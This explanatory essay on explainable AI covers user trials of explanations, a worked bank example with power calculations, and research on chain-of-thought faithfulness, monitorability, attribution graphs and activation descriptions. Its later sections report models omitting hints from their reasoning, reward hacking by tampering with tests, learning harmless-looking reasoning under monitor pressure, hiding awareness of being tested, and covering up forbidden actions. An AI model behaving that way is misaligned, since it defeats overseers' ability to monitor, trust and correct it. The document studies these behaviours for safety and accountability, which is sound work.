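### Readable models and missed mistakes

Inherently interpretable models need user tests too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. For some people the formula had two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it had eight. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the prediction. Everybody saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference between the groups' answers came from how the researchers presented the formula.

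People who could see the two-input formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-input formula as a black box. They would have done better to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, because the formula was more accurate than they were.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who could see the weights in a pricing formula were better at correcting its mistakes. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula's estimate was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the weights revealed it. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment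 they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference nearly disappeared. People who could see the weights also corrected the mistake better in the third experiment, in which everybody wrote down their own estimate before seeing the formula's.

The participants were members of the public doing a short paid task online, so trained loan officers might do better. Still, participants could predict what the simple formula would do, but were less likely to notice its mistakes than the black box's. Vendors often conflate these two abilities. A lender that relies on its staff to catch errors should test whether they do, and could ask them to assess each application before they see the model's output.

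### Specialists who misread explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each had charts from either SHAP or an additive model, an inherently interpretable type that adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

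Only four of the eleven recognized the jump as a problem, and on average they found 2.5 of the six. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group rated the altered explanations as no less reasonable than the others rated the real ones. They had less confidence in the model, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong and blamed the model instead of the charts, but they considered the model about as ready for use as the others did. People read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's.

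The online bank should therefore not assume that its validator's expertise means she understands the attribution scores. If she had not also rerun the network, she might have accepted a plausible explanation for the telephone numbers and investigated no further.

### Doctors with biased advice

Regulators sometimes hope that explanations will help professionals catch an AI system's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician judged two cases without AI and then six with AI advice, three from an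 ordinary model and three from a model with a systematic bias. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

| Advice | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A developer might have recognised the fault at once. The clinicians saw the explanations, but most of the harm from the biased models remained.

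Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations did not mitigate the harm is slightly too strong. The explanations recovered 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +7.2, so they may have recovered more than half of the loss or none of it. But a hospital that buys explanations as a safeguard against bias needs evidence that they work, which this trial does not provide.

### Trials that favour explanations

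A trial can make explanations look effective by comparing the wrong groups. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis, combined 1,955 comparisons and found that people with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation. If a vendor compares staff who have AI and explanations with staff who have neither, the AI's answers alone could produce the whole gain. The comparison group should get the same AI without the explanations.

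Trials that made this comparison have had mixed results. Haag (2024) conducted a meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, because published findings on task performance were inconsistent. Across pooled studies, explanations add little on average to the AI's answer alone, and studies with a higher risk of bias tend to report larger gains.

Some recent trials did find a benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their system gave reasons that dermatologists use and marked the relevant part of the image. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 79.9% with plain AI, which gave no explanations, to 82.7% with explanations. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They had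 already diagnosed the same images with plain AI, so practice may account for part of the gain. An earlier trial with 116 clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy over plain AI.

The largest gain over AI advice alone appears in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, some without help and others with advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. Radiologists who got step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who got only a diagnosis.

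Part of this gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step version. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which the advice was equally good in every format. This restriction also removed the cases in which the advice made the most difference. They suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the plain output.

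The gains over AI alone look like this:

| Trial | Audience | Gain from explanations, in percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | 7.2 | Yes |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatologists | 2.8 | Yes |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Hospital clinicians | 2.3 | No |
| Brain-scan trial in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | Neurosurgeons | 0.8 | No |

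In the last of these trials, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding SmoothGrad maps brought it to 88.5%. This trial was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

Explanations also appear to help people without medical training. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 people sorted radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and they performed better with explanations. In *Transferable XAI* (2026), people who received explanations were better at estimating a system's output in a new domain. Predicting a system's output comes closer to understanding the system than making a correct diagnosis does.

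Adding a chatbot does not guarantee that understanding will improve further. In the early results of *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), people who could ask a chatbot about a model correctly answered 50% of the questions testing their understanding of it, compared with 47% for people given a fixed set of questions and answers. Chance could easily explain this difference. Guessing would have given 20%, so both groups had learned something.

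### A test with refused applicants

This hypothetical test shows how the online bank could check its new letter, and how easily it could misread the result. The bank selects 200 refused applicants and randomly splits them into two groups of 100. One group gets the letter with the counterfactual explanation, and the other gets a refusal with no explanation.

Each applicant then answers one question about a change to her own application, such as "Would we have approved you with card balances $600 lower?" The bank finds the right answer by making the change and rerunning its system. It chooses questions whose right answer is "yes" for half of each group, so people who guess will be right about half the time.

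Sixty-two applicants answer correctly with the letter and 55 without it, a difference of 7 percentage points. The marketing department could truthfully announce that the letter "increased correct answers by 13%", since 62 is 13% more than 55.

But another 200 applicants might have given quite different results. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance from one such test to the next:

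standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.07

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the difference, from about −7 to +21 points. It includes both zero and a gain of 20 points, so the test establishes neither that the letter helps nor that it is useless.

The test was too small for the effect that the bank was looking for. If the letter really raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 62%, a test of this size would detect the gain only about one time in six. To detect it four times in five, which statisticians call 80% power, the bank would need

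n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.07² ≈ 770

applicants in each group, or about 1,540 altogether. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Larger gains need far fewer people. About 85 in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 55% to 75%.

Baer and colleagues had the same difficulty. In their experiment, people given 85% faithful heatmaps scored 6.6 points lower than people given perfect ones, but the interval for that difference ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so they called the comparison inconclusive. They had about 50 people in each group and asked each person 20 questions. Asking more questions reduces the influence of lucky guesses but not the differences between people, which were large.

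Suppose the bank repeats the test with 1,540 applicants and gets the same percentages. This shows that the letter helps, but not that the system is explainable to applicants. If everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses, a score of 62% means that only about 24 in 100 applicants know it, compared with 10 in 100 without the letter. The credit union set itself a minimum of 90 in 100. A comparison between the two groups can show that the letter helps, but to show that applicants understand, a high enough share of those who got the letter must know the answer. A vendor may have evidence for only one of these claims.

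### Whether user tests reward persuasion

One objection to user tests is that they may favour persuasive explanations over true ones. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reported on an experiment in which members of the public made diagnoses with help from AI. Explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, the explanations improved people's accuracy by 13.4%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the AI's answer alone.

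If the AI is usually right, an explanation can improve people's scores on a test of decisions just by persuading them to accept every output. Suppose the online bank's network decides correctly in 90 out of 100 test cases, and loan officers working alone decide correctly in 80. An explanation that persuades the officers to accept every output raises their score to 90, even if the explanation is entirely false. Testers can detect this by including enough cases in which the system is wrong and reporting the results for those cases separately, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

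When people are asked to predict the effect of a change, a false explanation is less likely to pass just by being persuasive, because their answers are checked against the system's output. An applicant who believes the false explanation "Your income was too low" will wrongly predict what happens if her income changes. But a false explanation can still pass if it happens to predict well in the cases tested. If most applicants with low incomes also have high card balances, people told "we refuse people with low incomes" would predict most refusals correctly, even though the network was responding to the balances. Only a test of faithfulness, such as changing the income alone, would reveal that the explanation is false.

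Faithfulness tests can't replace user tests either, because a faithful explanation may still not help its user. The clinicians in the Michigan trial saw explanations that pointed to the actual fault, and more than half of Baer and colleagues' participants who had perfect heatmaps gave fewer than 16 correct answers. Researchers sometimes object that people are biased and that representative samples are hard to assemble. Suh and colleagues reply that the standard datasets for measuring accuracy have the same faults and researchers use them anyway.

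The bank can save effort by testing faithfulness first, since that needs only the network and some old applications. Rerunning the network a few times would show that "Your income was too low" is unfaithful, so the bank could drop it before any applicant had to read it. The sentence about card balances would pass, and the bank could then test whether applicants understand that it is not a promise.

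## Claims about large language models

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike the online bank's credit network, it produces an answer when asked for its reasons. Suppose the bank buys such a model to read loan applications, decide on them and write to the applicants. The vendor says the model is explainable because "it shows its reasoning" and because "researchers can read its internals". The vendor doesn't specify to whom the model is explainable, and both statements could be true even if refused applicants have no idea why the bank refused them.

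### What the written steps leave out

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides measure 5 and 12 centimetres. To find the perimeter, a model typically writes that it needs the third side, calculates √(25 + 144) = 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Writing the steps down often improves the answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. It also lets a person check the arithmetic.

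A model does billions of arithmetic operations to choose each token, and none of these operations appear in the text it writes. Barez and colleagues point out that the operations run in parallel, while text can only present steps one at a time. To find √144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a method for square roots, and match the question to similar ones from its training. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought, the model still answered 12, so its answer did not depend on that step.

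Models also correct mistakes without mentioning them. For example, a model may write that a triangle's third side is 16, then use the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter. The written steps would give the wrong total, so the right one must have come from somewhere else. In other experiments, models solved problems they had previously failed once researchers added meaningless tokens, such as rows of dots, which allowed more computation without adding any written reasoning. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought may therefore be unrelated to its content.

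Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use the technique treat it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

The paper's evidence supports the claim about sufficiency, but its argument from parallel computation is weaker than it seems. As with the sentence "Your card balances were too high", an omission matters only if the omitted information would have changed the decision. Much of the research on parallel paths also used small models, as the paper acknowledges.

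Some researchers reply that the written reasoning is useful even if it is unfaithful. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data and then justify it with textbook medicine, which a doctor can check. The justification helps her decide whether to accept that diagnosis, but she learns nothing from it about when copying will lead to a wrong one.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

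Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare with the text it writes, so researchers plant a reason themselves and check whether the text mentions it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long obsolete, using prompts with worked examples that always had the right option in the same position. The models then often chose that position for new questions, and their accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations argued in detail for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

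Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models, trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the answer is C. If the model switched to C when given the hint, the hint had caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

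Another reported example is a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 through an invented step, turning 0.8 into 4/5 and then into 4. An analysis of the model's internal values showed that the answer came from the hint and that the written steps had little effect on it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning can also be unfaithful on standard test questions, without artificial hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. If the bank's model answered "yes" both to "Is Ms A a greater risk than Mr B?" and to "Is Mr B a greater risk than Ms A?", at least one of its arguments could not be the reason for its answer. Models trained to reason were more faithful than the others in the study, but not entirely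 faithful.

The rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 39% of the time in the Anthropic study, but 59% in another experiment that Barez and colleagues cite. In that second experiment, its predecessor without reasoning training mentioned them 7% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, also reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A vendor who says "our model's reasoning is 90% faithful" should therefore be able to describe the test.

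An explanation can also leave something out without stating anything false, as when a chain of thought fails to mention a hint but describes real steps. For a refused applicant, though, an omission can be as harmful as a false statement, because she will try to fix the reasons she was given.

The bank can run a hint test on its own model. In this invented example, the validator takes 200 applications that the model approves and adds the line "The branch manager would decline this one" to each file. The model now refuses 50, and its written reasoning mentions the manager's remark for 12 of those. For the other 38, it gives only reasons such as a short credit history.

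She also has to allow for chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. When she reruns the original 200 files without the remark, the model refuses 6, so the remark caused roughly 44 of the 50 refusals. Even if all 6 chance refusals are among the 38 whose reasoning doesn't mention the remark, the reasoning left out the real cause in 32 of 44 cases, or 73%. An American lender that took its reasons for refusal from this text would probably break Regulation B by leaving out a principal reason.

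### Reasoning as a warning signal

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's written reasoning can be valuable even to someone who doesn't rely on it as a full explanation. Because current models reason in ordinary language, a person or another AI system can read the reasoning and look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They call this opportunity new and fragile. The paper's signatories include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute.

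*CoT Monitoring* describes OpenAI's earlier use of an older model, GPT-4o, to read the reasoning of a more advanced one during training on programming tasks. The monitor checked for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests its code has to pass. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught much more reward hacking than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The paper leaves open whether the reasoning was fully faithful, but the monitoring did not require full faithfulness to work.

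Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a system's behaviour from what the system writes. It differs from explainability in its audience and purpose. A developer watching a million tasks benefits from a monitor that catches 80 of every 100 shortcuts, because even incomplete warnings lead to repairs. A refused applicant gets only one letter explaining the decision and can't tell whether it is misleading.

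The overseer can also be an AI. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains what a reader needs to reach the answer), and suggests that researchers might also study whether AI monitors can understand reasoning that people cannot. A model whose reasoning only AI monitors could understand would be monitorable but not explainable to people.

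Reasoning that appears faithful can still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors, as in earlier work described in *Lie to Me*. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which monitoring can fail. The reasoning may lack the necessary information, it may contain the information in a form that nobody can easily understand, or the monitor may read a clear statement and still predict the wrong behaviour. Only better reasoning from the model can fix a lack of information, while a better monitor might fix a wrong prediction.

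Monitoring a model's written reasoning works best on difficult tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* refers to findings that when a task is hard enough, the written steps become a necessary part of the computation, so a model cannot complete the task without revealing how. A decision on a small loan is probably too easy to require written steps. The bank's model could decide to refuse the loan before it writes anything and produce the reasoning afterwards, so the claim that a model shows its reasoning applies poorly to consumer lending.

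### When training changes the text

Results from Google show that training can easily degrade the signal from a model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on that reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

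The run did not belong to any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. If the number of shortcuts rose in step with those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have changed like this:

| Shortcuts | Start of the run | End of the run |
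|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A count of suspicious words alone would have shown a large improvement while the model was getting worse. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention them less. Barez and colleagues describe a similar result from OpenAI, where models whose rewards depended on a reasoning monitor learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept using harmful strategies.

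A buyer should ask whether the vendor rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning during training. The vendor may have trained the reasoning to look tidy, polite or compliant before showing it to customers, which makes it more pleasant to read but less useful as evidence.

Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be fixable, because *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that training models specifically for monitorability improved it, even in models where it had deteriorated. The paper does not establish how long the gains last under further training or against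 a model that tries to evade its monitor.

### Tracing a sum inside a model

The vendor's other claim is that researchers can read a model's internals. This claim rests on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a trained network. One of the field's main tools is the attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers make these graphs, which they applied to their model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

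The researchers begin by training a replacement model that imitates parts of the original language model. The original's artificial neurons are hard to read because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The replacement instead has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. The researchers name a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it.

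For a given prompt, software then calculates how much each active feature contributed to others and to the next token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which uses the technique to check written reasoning against a model's internals, gives the formula:

A = a × w

Here a is the source feature's activation, w is its influence on the target, and A is its contribution. A feature with an activation of 3 and an influence of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The software draws the features as points and the contributions as arrows, and removes those that matter little. Researchers then group features with similar roles to produce a diagram they can follow.

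Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its graph has a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a nearly direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

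The best-known example is the sum 36 + 59. The graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the result, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrives at roughly 92. The other determines the last digit, using a feature that works like a memorised table entry for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

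The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it does not appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned the two paths because they produced right answers, and learned to explain addition separately, by imitating explanations in its training text.

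The model gave this account after it had answered, so it was not a chain of thought. Similarly, when a loan applicant asks a bank's model why she was refused, the answer will resemble the reasons lenders usually give, whether or not those reasons affected her case.

### About a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough estimate because they found the success rate difficult to quantify, and they chose the prompts themselves. It does not show, for example, that the method would explain a quarter of a bank's refusals.

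Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so the graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for the difference. The replacement model also reuses the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining how they arose. Anthropic's accompanying summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, states that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

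Reading the graphs used to take a lot of work by hand. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that all earlier circuit tracing relied on ad hoc human interpretation of each feature, and they present a system that groups and describes the features automatically. They used it to find groups of features behind a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice it would normally refuse. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) simply gave the feature descriptions to a language model and had it group the features. The model found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas.

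Automation has made the work faster, and Patel and his co-authors could annotate 1,000 graphs to look for interesting ones. But for the prompts about capitals, everybody already knew that the intermediate step should be a place such as Texas. Automation also leaves the gaps between the replacement model and the original unchanged.

### Turning internal values into sentences

A newer method describes a model's internal values, called activations, in words rather than diagrams. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns activations into an English description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original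 activations.

Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but had not written so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, reports signs of this on 26% of problems in a standard programming test, but in less than 1% of real conversations. This matters to developers because a model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each.

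The descriptions are much easier to read than attribution graphs, which, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "don't speak for themselves", but not necessarily more reliable. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and that they change with the network layer researchers examine. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a particular phrase. A natural language autoencoder is a post hoc method with fluent output, and its training does not directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods, and a vendor who shows such descriptions to customers should do the same.

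Other tools extract less information from a model and come with more modest claims. The Jacobian lens lists the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model uses, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

### From full understanding to particular questions

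Two leading teams have given up full understanding as their main goal. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and judges its methods by the results. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and developing something more complicated only if these fail.

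In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a case from Anthropic in which researchers wanted to deal with a Claude model's awareness of being tested. They found that simple steering, which pushes the model's internal numerical values in a chosen direction, worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead", because Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

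*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that measuring progress by results rewards whatever changes a model's behaviour, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This objection matters for claims of explainability, though it may not trouble a safety team whose aim is to prevent harm. An engineer who stops a behaviour by steering has gained control over it but may know no more about its cause than before, so a vendor should not describe this as an explanation.

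Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. This work includes monitoring a model's internal values for misbehaviour that the model doesn't put into words. The team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, because developers need to know what drove a particular decision.

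If anything, this shift makes the research more relevant to explainability, because the definitions of explainability require people to understand only a stated aspect of a system, not the whole system. The reason a model attacked a particular server is one such aspect, and a developer with access to the model's internal values has a reasonable chance of finding it.

### Explainable to developers and to users

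A claim that a model is explainable to its developers can therefore be true if it is narrow enough, such as one limited to a small group of specialists and a single purpose. For example, Anthropic could say that its auditors, with access to the activations, can find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented a given test as a test, and that they have checked the finding by other means.

Attribution graphs are of little use to the bank's applicants. Applicants have no access to the model's activations, and the bank may not either if it rents the model over the internet. Each graph also explains the choice of only one token, while a 200-word refusal letter contains well over 200, and the decision may not depend on any one of them. Even if a researcher produced a graph for the token "refused", the applicant would get a diagram of features, which is less useful to her than the forty-line letter.

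Professional users are closer to benefiting. An obstetrician, for example, could follow and use an explanation that Lindsey and colleagues produced for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision. Its graph showed that the symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

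But she would need someone to produce it for her own patient while the patient waited. The researchers chose a textbook case. In another example, about a man short of breath, they could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing possible diagnoses at all. They warn that the tools are not advanced enough for anyone to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

Findings also go out of date when the model changes. The 2025 graphs describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a hospital or bank that uses a later model can't assume that model adds numbers or reaches a diagnosis in the same way. A vendor who cites interpretability research should say which model the researchers studied and whether the vendor is selling that model.

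The bank can still explain the language model's decisions by rerunning it, as it did with the credit network, but one run is not enough because the answers can vary. If the employee lowers an applicant's card balances by $900 and the model approves the loan in 14 runs out of 20, the bank cannot truthfully write "we would have approved your loan" in its letter. The wording of the application may also affect the result, and the employee can vary it in far more ways than forty numbers.

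A simpler arrangement is for the bank to decide by published rules, like the credit union's, and use the language model only to write the letters. The reasons for a refusal would then come from the rules, and the bank would not have to look for them in the model's chain of thought or activations. It would only need to check that each letter names the rule that applied and gives the applicant's figures correctly.
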